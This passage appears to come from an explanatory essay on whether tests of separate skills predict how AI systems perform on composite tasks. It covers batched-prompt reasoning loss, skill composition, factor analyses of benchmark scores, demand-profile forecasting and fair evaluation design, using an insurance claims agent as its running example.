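where m is a negative number that depends on the model and the set of questions. Its median was −0.54. For the newest of the seven models, Qwen3.8 27B, the median across question sets was only −0.15. The formula then gives these shares:

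| Tasks in the prompt | Reasoning per task at m = −0.54 | Reasoning per task at m = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 85% |
| 6 | 38% | 76% |
| 10 | 29% | 71% |
| 20 | 20% | 64% |

Most responses used less than a quarter of the context window (the maximum amount of text the model can process at once), so the models were not running out of space.

Easy and hard tasks lost about the same share of their reasoning, but the hard ones lost more accuracy. Suppose that a model uses 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on an easy question that needs 200, and 8,000 on a hard one that needs 6,000, when each is asked alone. In a prompt with ten questions, at the median rate, the model would use about 290 tokens on the easy question, which is still enough, but only about 2,300 on the hard one, which is far too few. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the tasks that took the most reasoning alone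 usually lost the most accuracy in a group.

To test whether shorter reasoning could cause the failures, the researchers gave models single questions and cut off the reasoning at roughly the length it had reached when the questions were grouped. Accuracy fell most on tasks that needed long reasoning, as it had in the groups. The drops were larger than in the groups, probably because cutting reasoning off midway is more disruptive than planning to reason briefly. The experiment supports the researchers' explanation, but they don't know why models shorten their reasoning.

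Two of the eight sets of questions showed no general loss: OneWordQA, which asks for single facts, and StrategyQA, which requires a few common-sense inferences. Most models were more accurate on these when given six questions together, perhaps because they tend to overthink such questions one at a time. The exception on OneWordQA was a DeepSeek model whose score fell from 81.5% to 28.6%, largely because it stopped following the required answer format. Many of its answers may still have been factually right, but software that depended on the format would have failed. By contrast, accuracy fell on nearly every problem from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, when a model was given just three at once.

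An insurer might put ten claims in one prompt to save money. These results suggest that the model would still handle simple claims well but would do worse on claims that need long reasoning, such as those with several exclusions. The average drop in accuracy could be small even if the drop on those claims were large.

### Which tasks are fragile

When a model had to do several tasks at once, it tended to lose accuracy on the same tasks at different group sizes. Its losses per task at one group size had a correlation of 0.81 with its losses at another, so one set of losses accounts for about 66% of the variation in the other. Between different models given groups of the same size, the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Both correlations are corrected for random error in the accuracy estimates.

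An evaluator can therefore test a model on some groups of tasks to learn which tasks are fragile, then predict how the same model will do in new groups. One model's results are little help in predicting another's unless the two had similar training, as with Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, whose results had a correlation of 0.56. An insurer that replaces the model in its claims agent would have to look for fragile tasks again, even if the new model had the same scores on every component.

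Li and colleagues also tried to predict fragility from a question's wording, which has so far been less dependable than measuring it. For open-weight models, using these predictions to group new questions saved 31% of tokens, and average accuracy fell by no more than half a point in any dataset. For Opus 5, which they had tested less, it saved almost no tokens and accuracy fell by two points.

All the groups consisted of independent tasks from the same dataset. The steps of a real claim differ from one another and depend on earlier results, which could hurt or help performance. For example, a misread receipt causes errors in later steps, but an agent that has already found the policy clause may have less to work out when it calculates the payment.

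### Skills that work alone but fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a more extreme loss. The researchers taught models each skill separately through a soft prompt, a small block of learned numbers placed in the input where words would normally go. The models themselves did not change. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps neighboring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. Other skills edit a name or a total in a record.

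To combine two skills, the researchers put both blocks in front of the input. They told the model which skills to use and in what order, so it had nothing to plan. When the model did all the work in one call, average accuracy was at most 7.6% in each of the seven combinations of model and task type. When the researchers ran the first skill in one call and the second skill on its output in another, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. The 88.2% figure includes one skill that the model had never learned properly, and rises to 98.1% without the version of the skills that contained it.

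The position of the blocks was part of the cause. When the researchers left an empty gap of 20 positions between a skill and its input, 63 of the 66 skill versions mostly stopped working. They then retrained the skills to tolerate such disruptions. On the smallest model, every retrained skill still worked when random filler was added, but adding a second skill suppressed the first in 73 of 81 cases. A skill could therefore pass a test for robustness to irrelevant material and still fail alongside another skill.

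The skills did combine with operations they had met during training, often perfectly. The researchers then trained skills alongside other learned skills, and median accuracy on the combined task reached 98.0% on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. When they replaced the partner skill with another version of it that scored at least 90% alone, accuracy fell to 12.7%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it fell from 95.3% to 0.5%. The component tests would not have predicted these drops, because they measured only whether each version performed its own operation, not whether it was compatible with the other skill.

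Adjusting a skill to work in a combined task could also damage the skill itself. After the researchers adjusted a skill using eight examples of the combined task, median accuracy on the skill alone was between 0.9% and 23%, depending on the model and which skill they adjusted. When they also included examples of the original skill, it stayed between 88.9% and 99%. On the smallest model, one repair worked in 90.4% of cases when the skill was combined with familiar skills, but in only 10.4% when it was combined with an unfamiliar one.

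These results come from learned input blocks on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, doing artificial tasks with exact answers. They may not carry over to large agents, which usually receive their skills as written instructions or software tools. In the same study, written instructions with examples worked much better than input blocks on the largest model. For edits to two different fields of a record, these instructions came within ten points of the two-call method for 16 of 18 pairs. The near-total failure therefore doesn't predict how a claims agent would perform, but it does give an insurer a reason to rerun whole claims after replacing a document reader with a new version that scores equally well when tested alone.

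### Explicit intermediate results

A second call gives the model both more computation and a written intermediate result, and *When Skills Fail to Compose* can't separate the two benefits. In that study, the second call also made the task take 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. A claims agent could similarly save the extracted facts in a form, then give the form to a fresh call that finds the clause. This arrangement is closer to the separate component tests, so component scores should predict its performance better.

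Liu and colleagues ran a seemingly similar test with pairs of mathematics problems. After working on the first problem, the model received the second with one of three prompts. Across four DeepSeek models, the success rate on the second problem was 36.2% when the prompt contained nothing about the first, 57.2% when it contained the first answer, and 58.3% when it also contained the reasoning. The 21-point difference between the first two prompts may not measure the benefit of passing on an intermediate answer.

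However, solving the second problem never required the answer to the first. The prompts also had different instructions, which might account for the increase. A problem counted as solved if any one of several attempts was right, even if the first problem's answer was wrong. The figures therefore don't measure how often a model completes a chain of dependent steps. They are better evidence that success on the same problem can depend heavily on the prompt around it, which also counts against the fourth premise.

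Writing down intermediate results can also hurt performance. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers inserted mistakes into a model's record of its earlier work and found that its later reasoning got worse, though less so for models that reasoned before answering. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary tests in which a model's final accuracy fell when it had to report every intermediate result, and also when it had to follow a strict data format. An insurer that adds a form between two steps should test the agent with the form in place, since filling it in is an extra task.

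### Training on combinations

Controlled experiments give strong evidence that models can learn to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B to perform 25 operations on strings of letters, such as removing the vowels. The operations had meaningless names, so the model couldn't guess what they did. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer was correct.

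After this training on single operations only, the model got about 90% of them right. Multiplying 90% by 90% gives a predicted success rate of 81% for two operations in a row, but the model got fewer than 25% right, a composition gap of more than 56 points. With three operations it almost always failed. When the researchers instead trained it on problems with two operations, it solved 64% of new two-operation problems, about 30% of those with three, and 15% of those with four. The test problems used operations that were not used in the reinforcement learning, so the model had learned something general about combining operations.

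The errors also changed. Without training on combinations, the model usually ignored part of the problem or misunderstood the order of the operations. With it, most failures were mistakes in carrying out a single operation. Even so, multiplying the success rates of individual operations overestimated performance on longer problems. The model solved 64% of two-operation problems, which is the result expected if each operation succeeds 80% of the time. At that rate, it would also have solved 51% of problems with three operations and 41% of those with four, but it solved fewer. One likely reason is that some operations make the string longer, so later operations have harder input than they would alone.

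The new ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on string combinations raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35% in models that already had the basic arithmetic skills. A model without those skills failed completely. The component skills were therefore necessary for the composite task but not enough.

Other experiments found similar gains. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% on groups of three problems after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on single problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate on new combinations of programming skills from near zero to between 60% and 70%. By contrast, models in *OMEGA* (2025) often scored above 69% on the individual mathematical skills they had learned,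 but mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the OMEGA models failed because their training contained no combined problems. The kind of combination may also matter. *RL Grokking Recipe* points out that a programmer can often join two pieces of code that already work, while a mathematics problem may require a new idea for combining two skills. The programming models still almost never solved problems that required a qualitatively different solution.

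Researchers disagree about where the ability to combine skills comes from. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* found that a model trained with reinforcement learning could solve problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that models learn to combine skills from worked examples before reinforcement learning, which maintains the ability but doesn't extend it to deeper combinations. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw models get better at choosing and carrying out strategies from earlier training, but saw no new strategies. These studies used different tasks, models and starting data, so they may all be right about their own cases. Either way, an evaluator can't tell from component scores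 whether a system has had suitable practice in combining the components.

### What component tests have to cover

He and colleagues compared training on single operations with training on sequences of them, using tasks such as inserting and deleting items in a data structure. Training on single operations often improved those operations but gave little or no help with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was greatest on tasks that split into branches whose results the model later had to combine. On these tasks, models scored almost perfectly on the single steps, but those trained only on single steps quickly fell to near zero on the whole task as it got longer. A small test in which models had to call several software functions gave a similar result.

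They also derived a bound on how badly a system can do on a whole task given its error rate on component tests:

probability of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the component error rate, and C measures how well the tests cover the situations that arise during the task. Each situation has a ratio, which is the number of times it is expected to arise in an error-free run divided by its share of the component tests, and C is the largest of these ratios. If a task has ten steps and the tests contain the same mix of situations as those steps, C is 10. A component error rate of 1% then guarantees a task failure rate of at most 10%, the same limit we get by adding up the error rates of the ten steps. If one situation is five times as common in the task as in the tests, C is 50 and the limit rises to 50%. The real failure rate may be much lower, but the component scores no longer rule out one as high as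 50%.

Tests give no guarantee about situations that never occur in them. Suppose the claims agent's calculation test always supplies one complete list of losses, but real claims sometimes require the agent to merge two overlapping lists. The agent could get a perfect test score and still count a laptop twice whenever it appears on both lists. Evaluators can improve their predictions by taking test inputs from the middle of real tasks instead of writing clean ones.

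A task's difficulty can depend on how its steps are arranged as well as how many there are. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models solving Countdown puzzles learned to combine two parts of similar size before they learned long, one-sided chains. Some arrangements stayed difficult after training even when the depth of the calculation was the same. Two claims that require the same skills the same number of times could likewise differ in difficulty because of how the results fit together.

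### Agents on long tasks

The latest software agents can finish tasks that take a person about a week, so losses of this kind don't prevent long composite work. Agents can write notes, run tests and repair mistakes, none of which was possible in most of the experiments above. But these time horizons are based on success on whole tasks, without separate tests of the steps, so they don't show how much each skill weakens inside a longer task.

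Long tasks may still cause the loss of reasoning that Li and colleagues found. They cite earlier work in which models reasoned less about a task when it came with irrelevant text, followed a conversation or was part of a larger task. They recommend that agents pass difficult steps to subagents that start with a clean context, but they didn't test this on agents.

Liu and colleagues analyzed data on longer runs from EdgeBench, a benchmark that records agents' scores over 12 hours. They used each agent's scores after two and four hours, along with results from other tasks, to predict its later scores on 252 model-task pairs. The median error was 3.8% of the actual score at six hours and 10.7% at 12 hours. An evaluator can thus learn a good deal from the early part of a long task, but this differs from predicting performance from component tests, because the early scores already come from the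 agent working on the whole task under the same conditions.

A more direct test of the fourth premise would compare an agent partway through a task with a fresh copy of the same agent. Suppose a claims agent has read the documents, found the relevant clause, and must now calculate the payment. The evaluator saves the clause and the facts the agent extracted, then lets the agent continue. The fresh copy gets only that saved material and the instruction to calculate. If the fresh copy calculates correctly in 98% of cases and the original agent in 93%, the longer context probably lowered accuracy by five percentage points. If both score 93% but the agent scored 98% on the separate test of the skill, that test was probably too easy, and a clean context would not solve the problem.

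## Separate skills or one general ability

Testing each skill alone and again inside the larger task takes a lot of work, and a single overall score might predict performance on that task just as well. Premise 5 is that the separate scores add information beyond general ability. Personnel psychologists have argued about this for decades, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

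### Why human test scores rise together

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and he explained this by a single general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes the research since then. In a typical set of cognitive tests, one general factor accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation between people. The general factors that researchers find with different sets of tests are nearly the same, with correlations above 0.95.

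Psychologists agree on the pattern but not on its cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that the pattern could arise without any general ability. Suppose mental work depends on 1,000 independent processes of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 processes, so their scores correlate at about 250/500, or 0.50. According to a later theory, having one ability makes it easier to develop others, as when a child who reads well learns mathematics faster.

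An employer can use the correlations whatever their cause, but the cause affects how widely they hold across other kinds of work. If Thomson was right, a general score will be a poor predictor of performance in a job that depends on processes the tests left out.

### Job equations that come out alike

Synthetic validity gives each job its own prediction equation. When the tests are strongly correlated, two equations can look different on paper and still select the same people. Suppose a psychologist gives reading three times the weight of arithmetic for clerks, and arithmetic three times the weight of reading for bookkeepers. If both tests are standardized and have a correlation of ρ with each other, the correlation between the two sets of predictions is

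(6 + 10ρ) / (10 + 6ρ)

This is 0.60 when the tests are uncorrelated, so the equations often rank applicants differently. It rises to 0.85 when ρ is 0.5 and to 0.95 when ρ is 0.8.

When the tests are strongly correlated, using one job's equation for another job lowers validity only slightly. Suppose each equation has the best possible weights for its own job and a validity of 0.50 there. If the correlation between tests (ρ) is 0.8, the clerks' equation has a validity of 0.50 × 0.95, or about 0.47, for bookkeepers. If the tests were uncorrelated, its validity for bookkeepers would be only 0.30.

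John Hunter argued in 1986 that general ability predicts performance mainly because able people learn a job faster and so know more about it. In the large military data sets he drew on, combinations of tests tailored to particular jobs predicted performance no better than general ability did. Kevin Murphy and two colleagues argued in 2009 that if all the tests correlate positively with one another and with performance, an employer gains little by choosing tests whose content matches the job.

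Frank Schmidt and In-Sue Oh used this reasoning against synthetic validity in a 2010 reply to Johnson and colleagues. They doubted that the method could achieve discriminant validity (here, evidence that predictions for different jobs really differ), without which the job analysis serves no purpose.

The predictions can be accurate even if this objection is right, because an equation that hardly changes between jobs can still predict well in all of them. The Army's SYNVAL equations, for example, predicted well but were somewhat weaker at distinguishing one job from another.

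### What Project A found beyond general ability

The Army's Project A provides some of the best evidence for separate scores, because it measured more than mental ability and more than one kind of performance. In 1990 Jeffrey McHenry and colleagues reported results for 4,039 soldiers in nine jobs. The table gives the average multiple correlation between each group of measures and three of the five dimensions of performance, after corrections for range restriction and overfitting.

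| Measures | Core technical proficiency | Effort and leadership | Personal discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cognitive ability | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Temperament | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Vocational interests | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Cognitive ability predicted technical work far better than the other measures did, but it predicted discipline poorly, half as well as temperament did. An army that cared mostly about discipline would therefore select different people from one that cared mostly about technical skill.

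Differences between jobs were smaller. Lauress Wise and colleagues found that one equation could predict most dimensions of performance in all nine jobs, but that the best weights for predicting core technical proficiency varied by job. A measure of interest in machinery, for example, is more useful for predicting who will be a good mechanic than who will be a good clerk.

Hunter's argument is therefore strongest for sets of mental tests, and weaker when the measures also cover what people like and how they usually behave. Evaluators of AI systems mostly measure capabilities, the counterpart of mental ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes also measuring propensities, or what a system tends to do. For the claims agent, measuring how often it asks about conflicting receipts might improve a prediction more than adding a fourth test of reasoning.

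### Factor analysis of benchmark scores

Researchers look for a general factor in AI systems with the same statistics that psychologists use on people. They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They standardize the columns, calculate the correlation between every pair, and look for a few hidden dimensions, called factors, that could produce those correlations. Each score is then a sum:

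score = λ₁ × factor 1 + λ₂ × factor 2 + … + a part specific to the benchmark

The factor values describe the model. The λs, called loadings, measure how strongly the benchmark depends on each factor. With only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for, here 81% and 64%.

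Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analyzed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and kept eight factors. They used language models to name each factor based on the benchmarks with the highest loadings on it, giving names such as everyday language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialized knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The factors don't follow the usual categories. MNLI and QNLI load on different factors, although both test what follows from a piece of text. Tests based on news sentences and on legal contracts share a factor.

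The eight factors reappeared when the researchers left out a random 30% of the models, which is good evidence that the factors don't depend on which models were in the table. But some of them are weak. The highest loading on the factor for social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so that factor accounts for only about 14% of the variation on the benchmark most closely tied to it.

Finding eight factors also doesn't rule out a strong general ability, because different sets of factors can fit the same correlations. Suppose two benchmarks both load 0.8 on a general factor, and load 0.4 and −0.4 on a second factor that contrasts them. Their correlation is 0.64 − 0.16, or 0.48. An analyst can rotate the axes so that one benchmark loads 0.85 and 0.28 on two new factors and the other loads 0.28 and 0.85. The correlation is still 0.48, but the result looks like two separate skills instead of one general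 ability and a small contrast. Analysts often prefer the rotated version because its factors are easier to name.

### Studies that find one dominant factor

Several studies find that a single dimension accounts for most of the variation in AI performance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed ten widely used benchmarks, and Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac.

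| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation in the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses a broader set of benchmarks and finds that the main component explains a smaller share of the variation, about half.

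These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the number of benchmarks. If k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the main component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.50, the first principal component explains 75% of the variance in a set of two benchmarks but only 51% in a set of 40. A set of five benchmarks can therefore seem much more one-dimensional than a set of 40 with the same correlations.

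The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor, but some benchmarks were correlated beyond what that factor could explain. These included a broad knowledge test and a school mathematics test, probably because the knowledge test includes science and mathematics questions. Another early factor analysis, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues in 2023, found three factors, while Ilić and Gignac found one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that cover too little of what AI systems might do.

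The general factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer found that the main component's share of the variation in scores on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for models released since September 2024, when reasoning models began to appear. Krakauer treats this as provisional because the later group has only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the main component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

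Epoch AI found a small second component, which was only borderline significant. Models at one end were good at tasks that require using software and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models furthest toward that end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

### Size, release date and the general factor

Children's height, vocabulary and running speed all increase with age. A factor analysis of these measurements in children aged 3 to 15 would find a strong general factor, but it would mostly reflect age and would be much weaker among ten-year-olds alone. AI models differ in release date and size, so a general factor found across them may similarly reflect those differences.

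Epoch AI compared benchmarks by how they rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But results for some benchmarks go back to GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and Epoch AI warns that such a wide range of release dates raises the correlations.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. Suppose that two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.80 with each other and 0.85 with the logarithm of size. Among models of equal size, their correlation would then be

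(0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28

Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and the capabilities influence the scores, with measurement error. When fitted to a large public leaderboard, this model no longer produced the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than an earlier method that did not separate size from capabilities. This is better evidence for premise 5 than a list of named factors, because the separate capabilities improved these predictions.

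It is still unclear why models improve on so many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want them all and developers work on them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

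An overall score should predict performance well even on an unusual task that no developer had trained for if the skills share one general ability (the deep view), but badly if scores rise together only because developers train for many skills at once (the contingent view). Epoch AI regards Claude's pattern of scores as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

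### What the factors imply for a new task

If one factor dominates, an overall score should be enough to rank systems on most new tasks, but not to predict their success rates. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one index of general capability and publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts a model's index into an expected score. Researchers draw each curve from the results of models that have already taken the benchmark, so a new task has no curve for converting the index into a success rate.

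To predict a score from eight factors, the evaluator has to know how much the new task depends on each one. Maimon and colleagues estimate these loadings by running 12 of their 60 models on the new benchmark, then predict the scores of the other 48. They tested the method on each of their 44 benchmarks in turn. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation above 0.85 on benchmarks that resembled the rest, but errors were larger on unusual ones.

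This would help an insurer shortlist models cheaply, but the prediction depends on the 12 trial runs, which show how hard the task is, as well as on component scores. A correlation of 0.85 also doesn't show that eight factors were necessary, since an overall score could produce a high correlation too. Maimon and colleagues found that a plain average of a model's task scores matched human preferences better than the average of its eight skill scores. The plain average had a correlation of about 0.86 with the model's rating in Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, while the skill average had a correlation of 0.73. The researchers attribute the plain average's success to a few benchmarks that closely match what people in the Arena reward.

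The factors also fit newer models less well. Factors estimated from 48 earlier models reconstructed those models' scores with an average error of 0.10 on a standardized scale, but for newer models the average error was between 0.32 and 0.42. An evaluator who relies on old factors may therefore make the largest errors on the systems that customers are most likely to buy.

### From demand profiles to forecasts

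Estimating a task's difficulty from its content is one way to avoid trial runs. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with ADeLe, the method that gives each task a demand profile.

GPT-4o, a language model, first rates every test question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. On the 18 scales, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

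Volume, the scale for the amount of work, is the closest thing ADeLe has to a measure of composition. Ten easy additions in one question require no more mathematical ability than one addition, but they give a system ten chances to fail. Without this scale, the researchers would mistake such failures for poor arithmetic.

Next, they estimate a system's ability on each scale. They use only questions where no other demand is higher than the one they are studying, because a question at level 4 for scientific knowledge might also require level 5 reasoning. They plot the success rate at each level, fit an S-shaped curve, and take the system's ability to be the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for natural science, based on 3,785 of the 16,108 questions.

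Unlike a factor score, this estimate uses only one system's results, so it doesn't change when a developer releases another model. Adding many hard questions would lower the system's average score but should leave its estimated ability about the same.

The simplest forecast compares a system's abilities with a question's demands on each scale. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system should fail because its second ability is too low. Strength on the third scale doesn't compensate, so this method works much like predicting from the weakest component.

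For their main tests, the researchers used a more flexible method called a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. They trained one for each of 15 language models, using the questions' demand ratings and the model's record of right and wrong answers. Each forest learns from that record how to combine the ratings. It doesn't use the model's ability profile, so its accuracy is evidence more for the demand ratings than for the 18 ability estimates.

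They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A forecaster that gives every question the same chance of success scores 0.50. The averages in the table give more weight to the more accurate language models.

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Typical error in forecast success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
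| Questions from held-out tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Questions from held-out benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on held-out tasks and dropped sharply on held-out benchmarks. The demand ratings therefore helped most on new tasks and benchmarks, which is where evaluators most need better predictions.

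An AUROC of 0.75 is still too low for many decisions about single cases. If an insurer compared a claim the agent would settle correctly with one it would get wrong, the forecast would rank them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. The drop on new benchmarks was also larger for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in the data, since 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands untested and contain few questions hard enough for the best models.

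### Separate demands or general difficulty

High accuracy on new tasks does not by itself establish premise 5. Each forest only has to predict which questions one system will answer correctly, and a single difficulty rating might account for most of its accuracy. Several of the 18 demands tend to rise together, and the researchers found that six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set.

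In the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) added other ways of rating questions as baselines, including a single scale for generic difficulty. Premise 5 requires this comparison, because separate ratings add information only to the extent that they predict performance better than the single scale.

The ability profiles are more direct evidence that systems differ in which skills they are good at. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training in step-by-step reasoning improved logic and mathematics even in small models. A large model without this training and a small model with it could therefore have similar overall scores but different strengths. An insurer that chose between them by overall score might pick the worse one for claims that need long calculations.

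In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) used 16 of the demand scales to choose a small, varied sample of questions from six benchmarks. They predicted a model's full score from its answers to 0.25% of the questions, with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. This reduces the amount of testing needed, but the sample comes from the same benchmarks as the score, so it isn't a test of prediction on new tasks.

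*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) recalibrates the scales using estimates of how many people in the world could answer each question. This should make level 4 on one scale easier to compare with level 4 on another. The paper doesn't extend the evidence to long composite tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on single text questions, and those models are now old. The strongest was OpenAI's o1.

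### Predicting performance in an unseen language

A mathematics problem in Marathi is a simple composite task because it requires both mathematics and Marathi. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether researchers can predict how models will do on such problems in a language the models haven't been tested in. The team wrote 100 templates for school mathematics problems in each of 15 languages, then varied the names and numbers to make 20 problems from each template. The calculations stayed the same across languages.

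In simplified form, their statistical model is

log-odds of success = model strength + language difficulty + problem difficulty + interaction

The interaction is how much better or worse a model does in a particular language than the model's general strength and the language's general difficulty would suggest. The researchers predicted a language's difficulty mainly from the amount of web text in it and its grammatical distance from English. To predict the results for each language, they refitted the equation on the other 14.

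Predictions of a language's average difficulty had a typical error of 3.2 percentage points. For a particular model in that language, the error was 5.98 points, 39% lower than the error from a naive average. Predicted and actual results for models had a correlation of 0.96.

That correlation is high mostly because strong models do well in almost every language. Adding the language features removed 92% of the variance between languages but only 23% of the variance in the interactions. Suppose two models are equally good in English, and the average model scores ten points lower in a new language. One of the two might drop four points and the other 16. An insurer could use the features to predict the ten-point average drop almost perfectly and still not know which model to buy.

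Some individual errors were very large. The model Apertus-70B solved 23% of the problems in English, but the equation had predicted 75%. Adding results from just ten templates in the new language reduced the error for a particular model from 5.98 to 4.19 points.

This is the clearest case of a general pattern in these studies. Researchers can predict how hard a task will be for systems in general much better than they can predict which system will have unusual trouble with it. Separate skill scores would help most with the second kind of prediction. School mathematics is an easy place to try this because the component skills are known and the calculations are identical.

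### Forecasts from a description alone

An evaluator may have only a description of the new task. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 descriptions of tests from research papers, along with the scores of GPT-4 or GPT-4o on those tests. They removed dataset names and any results from the descriptions, then asked other language models to predict the scores.

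For tests reported in 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 points for always predicting the overall average. In a small comparison, seven doctoral students who specialized in the field were off by 19.6 points on average, only slightly better than the 21.7 points for always predicting the average. Even specialists evidently find it hard to judge a test's difficulty from a description.

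GPT-5 was better at ranking scores. When two parts of the same test differed only in content, it correctly predicted which would have the higher score much more often than chance, especially when the real difference was large. Such forecasts could help developers decide which tests to build first. But they cover only two closely related models, so they are evidence about how hard the tasks are, not about the separate strengths of different systems.

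### What a fair test needs

A fair test of premise 5 needs composite tasks that were not used to build the predictions. New questions from a familiar benchmark are too easy a test, as the drop from 0.84 to 0.75 in Zhou and colleagues' results illustrates. For the claims agent, the evaluator could build the predictions using home and car insurance claims and test them on travel insurance claims.

The evaluator should also fix the predictions before any system attempts the held-out tasks. For example, if five lists of components, three combination rules and two ways of scoring are all reasonable, they give 30 different predictions, and the best of 30 will often look good by luck. Publishing the list, the rule and the predicted success rates in advance prevents the evaluator from picking the best prediction after seeing the results.

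Most importantly, the predictions should be compared with a strong baseline. The baseline should use the same information as the component method to give each system one overall score and each task one difficulty estimate. If the component method uses detailed ratings of a task's demands but the baseline has no information about difficulty, the component method may predict better only because the ratings indicate which tasks are hard.

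In *When Does a Skill Add Value?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a carefully matched baseline to test predictions of whether extra written instructions, which developers call "skills", would help an agent on a given task. Across five benchmarks and three agents, using the instructions selectively raised success by an average of 4.3 percentage points over using them at random equally often. Most of this advantage came from knowing which groups of tasks benefited. Evidence that the method could pick out the right tasks within a group was much weaker, except on one benchmark. An evaluator who reported only the 4.3 points could easily overestimate how specific the predictions were.

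Systems with similar overall scores and different profiles make the test more informative. Suppose agent A reads correctly 96% of the time and calculates correctly 88% of the time, while agent B has these scores reversed. Some claims require three readings and one calculation, and others require one reading and three calculations. If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, the predictions are:

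| Type of claim | Agent A | Agent B | Baseline for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three readings, one calculation | 77.9% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| One reading, three calculations | 65.4% | 77.9% | 71.6% |

The baseline uses each agent's average score of 92% for all four steps, so it predicts a tie on both types of claim. The component scores predict that each agent will lead by about 12 points on one type. If the agents tie on both, the separate scores have not improved on the baseline, even if the predicted average was accurate.

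The test also needs enough claims. With 50 of each type, the difference between the agents would have a standard error of about nine points, so a real 12-point lead could easily disappear by chance. With 200 of each, the standard error would be about 4.5 points. If each agent leads on a different type, that is stronger evidence of separate skills than a lead on one type alone, because an agent that was better overall would lead on both.

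## From test tasks to real deployment

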